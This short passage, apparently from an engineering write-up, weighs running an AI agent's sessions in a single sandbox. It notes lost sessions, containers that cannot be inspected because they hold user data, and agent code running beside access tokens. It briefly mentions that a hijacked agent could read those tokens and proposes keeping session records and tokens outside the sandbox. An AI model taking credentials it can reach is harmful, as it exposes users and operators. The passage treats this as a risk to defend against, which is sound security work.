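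The design works less well for a service where many sessions never run code, because each still has to wait for a sandbox. When one of Anthropic's containers failed, the session was lost, and engineers often couldn't open a faulty container to investigate because it held the user's data. The agent's code also ran beside access tokens that a hijacked agent could read. A team can keep the single sandbox and still avoid losing sessions or exposing tokens if it stores the session's record and the tokens outside the sandbox.
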